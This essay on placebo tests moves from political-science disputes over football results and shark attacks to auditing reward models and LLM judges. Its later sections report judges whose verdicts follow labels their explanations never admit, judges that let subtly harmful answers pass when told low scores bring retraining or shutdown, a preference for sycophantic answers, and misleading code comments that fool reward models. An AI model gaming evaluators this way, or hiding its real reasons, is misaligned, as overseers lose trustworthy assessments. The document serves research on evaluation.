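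Fowler and Montagnes replied that the original study had already used the games and votes from 1980 to 1984, so adding betting odds did not make them independent evidence. They also pointed out that Graham and colleagues' own preregistration plan had called those years "in-sample" and had described as "theoretically-relevant" some of the tests they now wanted to count for less. Fowler and Montagnes have the better argument on both points. Using all the available data gives the most precise estimate of an effect, but checking whether the first estimate was a fluke requires new data.

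Other studies disagree. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, matched almost a century of Irish election results with Gaelic games and found no relationship. Defenders of the football result cite a 2013 study by Miller of professional sports records and mayoral elections, and a 2017 paper by Busby, Druckman and Fredendall. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), which returns to the shark attacks of 1916, still describes recent studies of irrelevant events as reaching contrasting conclusions.

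### Sharks in New Jersey

Four people died in shark attacks in New Jersey in the summer of 1916, and Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election that November. Achen and Bartels first argued in 2002 that the attacks had reduced his vote along the shore. They compared four beach counties with the rest of the state, controlling for Wilson's 1912 vote share and for counties with strong political machines. They left out Essex County, which they considered an anomaly. Wilson did about 3.2 points worse than expected in the beach counties, with a p-value of about 0.01.

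Fowler and Hall (2016) challenged this result in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* They found no systematic effect on presidential elections across all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012. They also varied the choices in the New Jersey analysis, such as which counties counted as affected and whether to leave out one county. The result was not significant in 74% of the 396 combinations they tried.

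They used a placebo test to check the standard errors. The original analysis treated 20 counties as independent observations, but neighbouring coastal counties have much in common, so a slump in fishing could shift votes in all of them at once. Four counties whose votes shift for the same reason provide much less evidence than four that shift independently.

To measure the problem, Fowler and Hall used elections that sharks could not have affected. They took the 20 states with both coastal and inland counties and dropped every election with a fatal attack in the current or previous four-year cycle. That left 593 cases, each one state in one presidential election. In each, they compared the Democratic vote share in coastal and inland counties, controlling for the share in the previous election.

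| Result in elections without shark attacks | Expected with correct standard errors | Found |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 5% | 27% |
| p below 0.01 | 1% | 15% |
| Estimate larger than 3.2 points in either direction | No fixed value | 32% |

Fowler and Hall concluded that a more appropriate p-value for New Jersey would be about 0.32. If a test has a false-positive rate of 0.27 and a power of 0.90, a significant result multiplies the odds of a real effect by only about 3.3, compared with 18 at the usual false-positive rate of 0.05.

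Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that the supposed placebo was "a well-known drug", since the Gulf coast of Texas is well known to differ from inland Texas, and New York City from upstate New York. They argued that occasional swings in such places show only that many things influence elections, and that their critics never said what else could have moved the Jersey Shore in 1916. They also noted that the 27% included swings in both directions, so a significant loss for Wilson would arise about one time in seven.

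One in seven is still more than five times the nominal rate of 2.5% for a loss. If coastal counties often move apart from inland ones for ordinary political reasons, they may have done so in 1916 too. In *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019), Gelman calls the objection a statistical misunderstanding, because a critic can show that standard errors are too small without identifying the cause of any particular swing.

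Achen and Bartels make a stronger objection when they question whether the 593 elections resemble New Jersey's. States differ in how many coastal counties they have and how sharply the coast and the interior divide politically. The placebo analyses also didn't control for political machines, and Fowler and Hall acknowledged that they couldn't replicate the original method exactly. The 32% figure is an average over many states and years, so the right figure for New Jersey could be higher or lower.

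The two sides also disagreed about whether to include one small town in the data. A second analysis compared towns within Ocean County and found that Wilson lost 12.8 points in beach towns. When Fowler and Hall restored Seaside Park, a town with 90 voters in 1916 that Achen and Bartels had left out, the loss fell to 5.6 points and was no longer significant. Achen and Bartels defended the omission by citing railway routes, school enrolment and handwritten election records, which they said showed that residents of a neighbouring settlement had voted in Seaside Park in 1912. They may be right, but the result is still fragile because it depends so heavily on 90 voters.

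### Can a rational voter respond to a flood?

*Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) argues that even a real effect of shark attacks or floods on votes would not prove that voters are irrational. A disaster lets voters learn something about the government that they could not have learned in a quiet year, so it should affect elections even if nobody blames the government for causing it.

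Suppose voters think there is a 60% chance that the incumbent is competent and a 50% chance that the challenger is. In a quiet year they re-elect the incumbent. Now suppose there is a flood, which competent leaders handle well 90% of the time and incompetent ones 30% of the time. If the incumbent handles it well, the probability that the incumbent is competent rises to about 82% and voters keep the incumbent. If the incumbent handles it badly, which has a 34% chance of happening, that probability falls to about 18% and they choose the challenger. Floods therefore hurt this incumbent on average, even though every voter reasons correctly and knows that the flood was bad luck.

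The example also suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. Incumbents who handle a flood well should lose votes if voters simply punish incumbents for bad times, but gain votes if voters are learning about competence.

The objection has little force against the football study, since a game gives voters no information about a senator. It has more force against the shark study. Achen and Bartels defend their result by pointing out that 1916 was unusual, because shore resorts had vacancy rates of 75% in high season and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. These facts make an effect on votes more plausible, but they also make the attacks more relevant to judging Wilson, since a voter who thought he had responded badly could reasonably have held it against him.

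Achen and Bartels add that they never expected the typical shark attack to affect an election, so the analysis of all 97 attacks does not test their claim. Fowler and Hall answered that voters would then be ignoring about 99% of recorded attacks, which is hardly evidence of generally poor judgement. They also objected that Achen and Bartels had found no electoral response to locust plagues or Spanish flu and had faulted voters for that too. Achen and Bartels say that their theory predicts no punishment where nobody blames the incumbent. That is a fair defence of the theory, but if both a response and the lack of one count as evidence of bad judgement, no result could count as evidence against it.

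### Applying the lessons to AI evaluators

Even when an auditor assigns a feature at random, they should check that it is irrelevant. Suppose the auditor adds typing errors to half the questions in a test set, and a judge gives lower scores to a chatbot's answers to those questions. The chatbot didn't cause the errors, just as a government doesn't cause a flood. But the chatbot may have misread some of the questions because of them, and those answers would deserve lower scores. To show that the judge is biased, the auditor would have to keep the answers the same and make sure the questions are still clear despite the errors.

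A claimed bias should also lead to further predictions. If a reward model favours exclamation marks, then replacing them with full stops should lower the score, including on new prompts. It's less clear that five exclamation marks should score higher than one, because the model may respond only to whether there are any. If that prediction failed, it would be only weak evidence against the bias, as with the prediction that voters know which party holds each office. Before running each test, the auditor should decide whether the bias implies the prediction and whether the sample is large enough to check it. Fowler proposed that he and Hall work with Achen and Bartels to agree on tests in advance, and an auditor could do the same with the evaluator's developers.

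Political scientists have argued about whether results from the early 1980s count as new data. Auditors can avoid that dispute because they can usually generate new prompts and score new answers with little effort. They can repeat the whole test on material that played no part in the original finding, and report that result separately before pooling anything.

An auditor can count how often the same analysis shows a bias for a made-up label, as Fowler and Hall counted false positives in elections without shark attacks. The dispute over the coast shows that the label should be distributed like the real feature. If numbered lists appear mainly in answers about cooking and software, the auditor should assign the label to whole topics too, so that whatever affects scores for cooking questions can also produce false positives in the test.

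## Changing one irrelevant feature of an answer

Political scientists can't rerun an election with a different football result, but an auditor can score the same answer twice, once with a feature and once without it. This is the most common placebo test of an evaluator. The auditor chooses a feature that should not matter, makes a counterfactual pair from each answer in a sample, has the evaluator score both versions and averages the differences:

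average difference = (1/n) Σ [r(xᵢ, yᵢ with the feature) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ without it)].

Both versions answer the same prompt, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the difference. With a pairwise evaluator, the auditor counts how often the evaluator picks the version with the feature. If the feature doesn't affect its choice, and each version appears first equally often, it should pick that version about half the time.

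An average difference of 0.3 means little until the auditor compares it with the usual spread of scores. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If bold type adds 0.5 to the scores of half the answers and subtracts 0.5 from the rest, the average is zero although the evaluator responds to bold type every time. Adding lists to prose may not have the same effect as removing lists from answers that had them. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) treats the two effects as separate quantities and reports that they can differ substantially.

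Scoring and averaging are easy. Most of the difficulty is in making two versions that differ in only one feature.

### Edits made by a program

A program can make a small edit without changing any other character. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) transforms pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark in 28 ways. Some transformations follow a fixed template, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, or target code, mathematics or safety. *reWordBench* tests ten of the leading reward models of December 2024.

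They mainly compared rankings rather than scores, because few edits leave quality exactly the same. Ten quotation marks on each side of an answer don't change its meaning, but they look odd, so a slightly lower score might be fair. If both answers in a pair get the same quotation marks, the better answer should still rank higher.

The table shows the accuracy of one of the ten models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, where guessing would give 50%.

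| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and answers | 91% | 92% |
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Typing errors using neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Empty phrases such as "and true is true" at the end | 92% | 85% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
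| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| "# bad" after each correct line, "# good" after each wrong one | 93% | 22% |

The mathematics result also reveals a flaw in the benchmark. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, this model's score fell by more than 20 points, so part of its original 95% probably came from the boxed format. The same swap did not affect another model, InternLM2-20B-Reward.

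The comments don't change what either program does. When the correct program was labelled "# bad" and the faulty one "# good", the ten models' accuracy fell to between 10% and 63%. Adding "# bad" to both programs changed accuracy by seven points or less for eight of the ten models. An edit that favours the worse answer shows how much weight the evaluator gives the edited feature, but the effect often cancels out when both answers get the same edit.

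So a ranking test can miss a bias. Wu and colleagues found that some edits changed the scores drastically while accuracy stayed about the same, and they describe their accuracy figures as a kind of lower bound on the problem. Accuracy also stays the same if an edit makes 10 of 100 rankings wrong and corrects 10 others, even though the edit has reversed a fifth of the rankings. One model's accuracy on code rose from 70% to 91% when both programs carried the "# bad" comments, although comments that contain no information shouldn't raise accuracy any more than they should lower it.

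### Rewriting with a language model

A simple program can't make an answer more flattering or less technical, so auditors ask a language model to rewrite the answer and change nothing else. The model usually changes other things too. Even paraphrasing may have made some answers worse, which could account for part of the 16-point loss in the table. Wu and colleagues checked a small number of the paraphrases by hand and found them reasonable, but could not guarantee that the meaning had stayed the same.

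Reber and colleagues used film reviews to demonstrate the problem. They added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite every review to change its opening letter from a vowel to a consonant, or vice versa. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors, though it had not been asked to. The reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when the rewrite replaced its opening vowel with a consonant. The reward model was responding to the spelling, but comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

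Their remedy is to have GPT-4o change the feature and then change it back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typing errors and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero.

The estimator is

effect = (1/n) Σ [r(xᵢ, rewritten version with the feature) − r(xᵢ, rewritten version without it)].

If the original answer lacks the feature, the first rewrite has it and the second does not. If the original has the feature, the order is reversed. The formula does not use the original's score.

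To see when this works, suppose the score is a sum of two parts. One part, f, depends on the feature and on content that the rewriter leaves alone. The other, g, depends on everything the rewriter might disturb, such as spelling and tone. Comparing a rewrite with the original gives

f(with) − f(without) + g(rewriter's style) − g(original style),

when the rewriter has added the feature. The last two terms are the error. Comparing two rewrites gives

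f(with) − f(without) + g(style of one rewrite) − g(style of the other),

and the last two terms cancel on average if both styles come from the same distribution.

The proof in *RATE* therefore needs two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature. A rewriter that adds new facts when it lengthens an answer, but only cuts filler when it shortens one, violates this assumption. The second is that the evaluator's response to those side effects does not depend on the feature. An evaluator that deducts more for a spelling mistake in a long answer than in a short one violates this assumption.

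The cancellation also requires that a second rewrite add no unintended changes beyond those of the first. If each rewrite polishes the text a little more, the twice-rewritten version has an advantage, which lowers the estimate for answers that originally lacked the feature and raises it by the same amount for answers that had it. An auditor can therefore remove this error from the overall average by starting with equal numbers of both kinds of answer.

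The appendix to *RATE* prints scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a question-answering dataset, with length as the feature. Averaging them gives a small worked example:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 (short) | 0.138 (long) | 0.134 (short) |
| Four long answers | 0.123 (long) | 0.114 (short) | 0.114 (long) |

With the originals, the long versions score 0.029 higher in the first row and 0.009 higher in the second, an average of 0.019. With only the rewrites, the differences are 0.004 and 0.000, an average of 0.002, so about nine-tenths of the apparent effect of length disappears. One of the short originals, about early computer games, was loosely written and began without a capital letter. Its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it and fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most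 of the gain seems to have come from tidier prose.

Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect of length. But Reber and colleagues found a similar pattern in full datasets, where comparing long answers with short ones gave much larger effects than double rewriting. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That is probably too strong as a general claim, because their estimate measures only the effect of the kind of text GPT-4o adds when asked to change only length. Other kinds of padding could still raise an evaluator's scores even if this kind doesn't.

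The vowel experiment is better evidence for the method because we know the first letter of a review should have no effect on its score. This makes the experiment a placebo test of the audit. As the researchers put errors into more of the words, the estimates from the original reviews and from single rewrites grew more negative, but the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

Double rewriting can still fail if the feature makes no sense for the original text. One answer recommended bouillabaisse as an example of a seafood soup. The dataset classed it as negative in sentiment, so GPT-4o first made it more positive and then made it negative. The second rewrite called the soup a disappointing example, which made it a bad answer for someone who wanted a recommendation. The original scored 0.100, the first rewrite 0.102 and the second 0.051. The double rewrite therefore implies a large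 effect of sentiment, even though the original and the first rewrite scored almost the same.

### Length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to study five features common in chatbot prose. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the exaggeration, pairing the two rewrites. The questions about length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

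The researchers tested four open reward models and three language-model judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also collected three human judgements of each pair and took the majority as the human preference. They then calculated two figures:

skew = share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the exaggerated version,

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the evaluator disagrees with the human majority.

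The evaluators preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with people in about 40%. The researchers also correlated the difference in each feature between the two answers with the choice between them. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was slightly negative for human choices (−0.12) and moderately positive for a reward model's (+0.36). A correlation of 0.36 corresponds to about 13% of the variation in the reward model's choices.

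The training data may explain some of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one answer had structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. But as with length, the annotators may have been choosing something else that tends to accompany lists or technical terms.

The pairs have weaknesses too. The exaggerated version always came from the first rewrite and the plainer one from the second, so any extra polish from a second pass would favour the plainer version. In the printed example of vagueness, the vague answer also has a series of headings, which mixes vagueness with structure. The appendix gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. That may be a printing error, but if GPT-4o received this instruction, the "unstructured" answers may have kept some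 structure.

### Is the feature really irrelevant?

The human choices in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggest that exaggerating these five features rarely leaves an answer's quality the same.

| Feature | Reward models chose the exaggerated version | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Less often than people | About 50% |
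| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |

Structure often improves an answer. Numbered steps help someone assembling a bookcase keep their place, and a table makes it easier to compare three phone contracts. Bullet points would be a mistake in a letter of condolence. People preferred the structured versions about as often as the reward models did, so the 89.5% is not evidence of bias in an evaluator meant to predict readers' preferences. The same preference would be a bias in an evaluator meant to measure factual accuracy if both versions contained the same facts. An auditor can also sort the prompts beforehand into those that suit a list and those that don't. If a reward model favours lists equally in both groups, its scores probably don't depend on whether a list would help.

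Jargon shows the opposite problem. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected of an evaluator that ignores jargon, so they would pass a simple placebo test. But people preferred the plainer version in about four pairs out of five, presumably because it was easier to understand. An evaluator meant to reflect those readers' preferences should therefore penalise jargon. For specialists, the technical version might be more precise, in which case the evaluator should favour it.

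The same applies to length when the extra words are padding. People chose the longer version only about a third of the time, so a reward model whose scores didn't depend on length would still rate padded answers more favorably than readers do. The result could change if the longer version included a useful example. A real placebo for length needs extra words that neither help nor annoy the reader, and these are hard to find.

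Vagueness was not a placebo, because the researchers told GPT-4o to touch on many aspects of the topic without giving enough detail, which made the vague version worse by design. A good evaluator should rarely have chosen it, so the reward models' 61% is a more serious failure than the same figure would be for a harmless feature.

### People as the reference

Human judgement is a natural reference when quality depends on what readers find useful, but it is less reliable when people share the evaluator's bias. In the sycophancy pairs, people chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, compared with roughly 75% to 85% for the language-model judges. The judges clearly favour agreement more than people do, but the human figure doesn't show how often an accurate evaluator should choose the agreeable answer, because readers may enjoy having their opinions confirmed. If the user's opinion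 rests on a factual error, someone who knows the subject would be a better reference than a preference vote.

Human votes are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, after leaving out ties and three-way splits. Three people choosing at random between the two answers would score 75% on average. The actual scores were 71.9% for length, 74.1% for sycophancy, 77.3% for jargon, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. Annotators could also vote for a tie, which lets the score fall below 75%. Even so, the votes on length and sycophancy show little sign of agreement about individual pairs. The high figure for vagueness comes from three of the researchers, who labelled those pairs because the questions required expertise.

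This noise makes the 40% miscalibration hard to interpret. Suppose each annotator has a 65% chance of choosing the version most people prefer, which would produce an agreement score of about 77%. A majority of three would then choose that version 72% of the time, so even an evaluator that always chose it would disagree with the panel on 28% of pairs.

The difference between the average preferences is easier to interpret. Random votes pull the human figure towards 50%, so the true gaps for length and jargon may be larger than those in the table. But similar averages don't imply agreement on individual pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models' overall rate was close to the human rate, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably due to noise in the votes.

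An auditor can reduce these problems by asking narrower questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people which answer they preferred. An auditor checking whether an edit preserved the content would do better to ask whether either version contains a fact, a warning or an error that the other lacks. People can answer that without considering whether they prefer bullet points.

### Training evaluators on edited answers

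Developers can also use counterfactual pairs to train evaluators. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. For an answer y and its paraphrase y′, the penalty is

α [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²,

where α sets its strength. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the average loss of accuracy across the edits used on those questions fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. The training used only paraphrases, but it also helped with very different edits. It had a cost, though. Accuracy on the original hard chat questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on the edited ones rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On safety questions, the loss from edits also shrank, but accuracy fell on both the original and the edited versions. A smaller loss is therefore not enough to show that an evaluator has improved.

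Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained their reward models to penalise the exaggerated features. They added a feature to an answer annotators had rejected and trained the model to rank this version below the preferred answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon, but miscalibration for structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The 95% confidence interval for that change includes zero, though one would expect miscalibration to rise when a model learns to penalise something readers like.

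Srivastava and colleagues try to avoid editing spurious features, because changing one can also change quality, as when a paraphrase loses a qualification, and because developers may not know which spurious features an evaluator has learned. Their method, Crome, pairs two answers with an unrelated question. For example, one answer might explain the causes of the French Revolution in detail and the other briefly. Both are useless as answers to a question about changing a tyre, so Crome labels them a tie. The reward model should then learn that length, headings and confident wording do not by themselves make an answer better.

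For a tie, the training loss is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. On its own, this could teach a model to ignore the answer altogether. Crome therefore also includes pairs in which a language model has raised or lowered a real quality, such as factual accuracy, and labels the better version as the winner.

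With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the starting model and a pairwise format, Crome averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds comparisons unrelated to the prompt. The gains were largest for safety and reasoning. When the model scored each answer separately, Crome beat RRM on average but was less accurate on hard chat questions (65.8% compared with 69.2%).

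Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt reWordBench, which was not yet public, and found that Crome was more accurate than the models it was compared with on 21 of 23 transformations. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, only slightly better than the 21.5% drop for RRM. Most of Crome's lead on the edited answers therefore seems to come from higher accuracy on the unedited ones, rather than from lower sensitivity to the edits.

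In their comparison of different kinds of tie, every version with ties did better than a version without them. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. On the edited answers, the best results came from ties in which a language model rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's quality but kept its original style. Avoiding edits therefore has a drawback. The tie label for unrelated questions is also only approximately right, since an insulting answer is worse than a polite one even if neither has anything to do with the question.

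### Checking the pairs

No single check can show that two versions differ in only one feature, but several can catch the common failures:

- Count words, headings, numbers and spelling mistakes in both versions. Apart from the chosen feature, the averages should match.
- Show people the two versions in random order, without telling them which is the edited one, and ask whether the content is the same. They will notice a list, but they don't need to know what the study is about.
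- If adding the feature also makes the answer longer, make a third version with the same number of extra words and without the feature. Comparing the two longer versions removes the effect of length.
- Ask the language model to rewrite some answers without changing the feature. Any consistent change in score comes from the rewriting itself.
- Read the pairs with the largest differences in score, which are the most likely to contain a lost fact or an added one.
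- Report how many pairs failed these checks, and make the decision to exclude them before seeing the scores.

Automatic measures of similarity can miss edits that change an answer's meaning. For some of their transformations, Wu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 between numerical representations of the original and edited text. This would catch an edit that turned an answer into nonsense, but it could miss the deletion of a single "not" that reverses the advice.

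Even with perfect pairs, an evaluator that gives every answer the same score will pass every test in which the score should stay the same. The auditor therefore also needs edits that should change the score, such as replacing a correct dose with a dangerous one. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing language-model judges, generates both kinds of edit. In preliminary experiments with four judges and four benchmarks, no judge was reliable throughout.

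## Changing the labels around an unchanged answer

An auditor can test an evaluator by keeping the answer fixed and changing only what surrounds it, such as the author's name, the file name or the instructions to the judge. Editing the answer could change its quality, but here the text is identical in every condition, so any change in the verdict must come from the surroundings or from randomness in the judge. This makes it the cleanest placebo test of an evaluator, although the auditor still has to check whether a label carries real information about quality.

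### Identical answers and swapped order

In the simplest version, the auditor gives the judge the same answer twice. A sound judge should call a tie or give both copies the same score, apart from random variation.

The auditor can also swap the order of two different answers, without knowing which is better. If the judge picks an answer when it comes first, it should still pick that answer when it comes second.

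Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the effect of answer order in two ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which reversing the order changes the winner. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts favoring the first answer, across both orders. Among 21 judges tested on MT-Bench, a benchmark of general questions, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 had a position bias of 0.004, while GPT-5.4 had 0.083.

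A judge can have low position bias and still have a high flip rate. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It picks whichever answer comes first in 20 pairs, whichever comes second in another 20, and the same answer both times in the remaining 60. Its position bias is zero, but its verdict changed with the order in 40 pairs. Rerunning a judge with the answers in the same order won't reveal order effects either. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave almost the same verdicts on repeated runs (reliability above 0.95) but had position biases above 0.10.

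The result can also depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries, 908 comparisons were order-sensitive, and it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. When an auditor combines the two orders, a judge that behaves this way gives each summary one vote. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) calls this pattern a position tie, and it is not evidence that the two answers are equally good.

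### Five ways to label two summaries

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested labels on a new collection of 1,000 summaries of texts about business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs and judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties.

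Each judge compared the summaries under five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| True | Summary 1 has the label "LLM" and summary 2 the label of a traditional summarising program |
| Flipped | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible labels that carry no information |
| Reveal-after | The flipped labels first, then the true ones, with a chance to revise |

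For paraphrases, even the "true" labels are half false, because a language model wrote both summaries.

The researchers compared each labelled condition with the blind one and separated the movement into three parts. For the side that the label favours,

shift towards the favoured summary = max(0, share choosing it with labels − share choosing it blind).

They calculated the shift towards the other summary and the shift into ties in the same way. They also reported the favoured side's share of all movement. That share can mislead, because a judge that changes 5 verdicts in 1,000 gets the same share as one that changes 500 if all the changes are towards the favoured side.

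Tapwal and colleagues also compared three ways of judging. A direct judge gives a verdict and a brief explanation. A judge with structured reasoning first considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. A judge with locked evidence writes notes on each criterion, quoting the text, before it states any preference. It then has to score the summaries using only those notes, which it can't change.

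The table shows the reported shift towards summary 1 when the judges saw placebo labels.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Structured reasoning | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.010 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.000 |

Some of these figures don't match the paper's counts. As a direct judge, Llama chose summary 1 in 470 of 1,000 blind comparisons and in 680 with placebo labels, a shift of 0.21. For Mistral, the counts give a shift of 0.45. Qwen's zeros are also misleading, because its verdicts moved toward summary 2. As a direct judge, it went from choosing summary 2 in 54% of comparisons to choosing it in 77%.

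The larger shifts under structured reasoning don't necessarily mean that reasoning makes judges more sensitive to labels, because the judges' starting points differed. Direct judges never called a tie, although the instructions allowed it, so Mistral already chose summary 1 in 55% of blind comparisons. That share could rise by at most 45 percentage points, and it did rise to 100%. With structured reasoning, Mistral called a tie in 71% of blind comparisons and chose summary 1 in only 21%, so a rise of up to 79 points was possible. Gemma ended up choosing summary 1 less often under structured reasoning (54%) than as a direct judge (96%).

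Locked evidence almost eliminated the shifts, but the judges using it also called ties in 82% to 94% of blind comparisons. A judge that always called a tie would show no shift. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as correct when two answers have the same content, but as a sign that the judge has become less able to detect differences when the answers differ moderately in quality. Tapwal and colleagues compared language-model summaries with much weaker ones from traditional programs, and the judges chose the better summary at least 97% of the time. But they don't say which judging method produced those verdicts, so the test doesn't establish that judges using locked evidence can still detect real differences.

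### Do the judges follow the label?

If a judge follows the labels, swapping them should reverse its choice, but the direct judges mostly kept choosing summary 1. Mistral and Zephyr chose it every time with either set of labels, and Gemma chose it 1,000 times with the true labels and 800 times with the flipped ones. The presence of labels therefore seems to have mattered more than their content. Perhaps labels of any kind led these judges to favour the summary numbered 1, although the researchers say they randomised the order. This condition is also hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about which summary the flipped labels favour.

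The reveal-after results have a similar problem. Direct judges and those with structured reasoning changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after seeing the true labels, compared with 5% to 22% for locked evidence. But direct Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts even though it had chosen summary 1 every time under either set of labels. Being asked a second time may have prompted many of the changes by itself. The researchers could have tested this by showing some judges the same labels again and counting how many verdicts changed.

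When the two summaries were identical and only the labels differed, the judges called a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 comparisons, and the remaining choices were nearly balanced. The labels had large effects on paraphrases but almost none on exact copies. The most likely explanation is that labels decide near-ties. This matters more for a ranking than for a single verdict, because if two companies' models write equally good answers and the judge always favours one company's name, that company wins every close comparison.

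### Reasons and verdicts

A judge's explanation can change even when its verdict doesn't. To measure this, Tapwal and colleagues used cases where a judge gave the same verdict blind and with flipped labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compared it with the embeddings of two descriptions, one for each label. An explanation scored 1 if it was closer to the favoured label's description, 0 if it was closer to the other, and 0.5 if neither was closer.

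Mistral averaged about 0.43 and Llama between 0.25 and 0.35, while the other three judges scored 0.10 or less. The researchers conclude that Mistral and Llama wrote explanations that fitted the label even when it hadn't changed their verdict. The comparison between judges supports this only weakly, because all five averages are below the neutral value of 0.5, so on this measure the explanations were usually closer to the *other* label. A better comparison would score the blind explanations of the same pairs and check whether the score rises when the labels appear. The researchers describe their measures of explanations as relative diagnostics.

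There is better evidence for the opposite mismatch, where the verdict follows the label but the explanation doesn't mention it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer in each pair as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped the dates. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. On the factual pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 than when it was dated 1950, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. For Claude 3 Haiku on the creative pairs, the difference was 71 percentage points, and again no explanation mentioned the date.

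Mentioning the date didn't prevent the shift either. The date appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's explanations of factual verdicts, and the model still had a shift of 32 points. An auditor who only reads explanations would therefore miss most of these effects, and even an honest explanation doesn't show how the judge would have decided without the label.

### Telling the judge what is at stake

A test can also vary what the judge is told about the consequences of its verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label the same 1,520 answers safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgements. The answers were a mix of safe answers, refusals, subtly harmful answers and openly harmful ones. The baseline prompt told the judge only that it was a helpful assistant. The other prompts added either that low-scoring models would be retrained,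 that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would go to millions of users.

The largest effects on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, were for the subtly harmful answers:

| Judge | Called unsafe at baseline | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | −6.0 points | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
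| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |

The 9.8-point drop means DeepSeek-R1 flagged about 30% fewer of these answers. The researchers had expected the prospect of wide release to make judges stricter, since mistakes would affect more people. They suggest that any mention of high stakes makes a judge avoid conflict.

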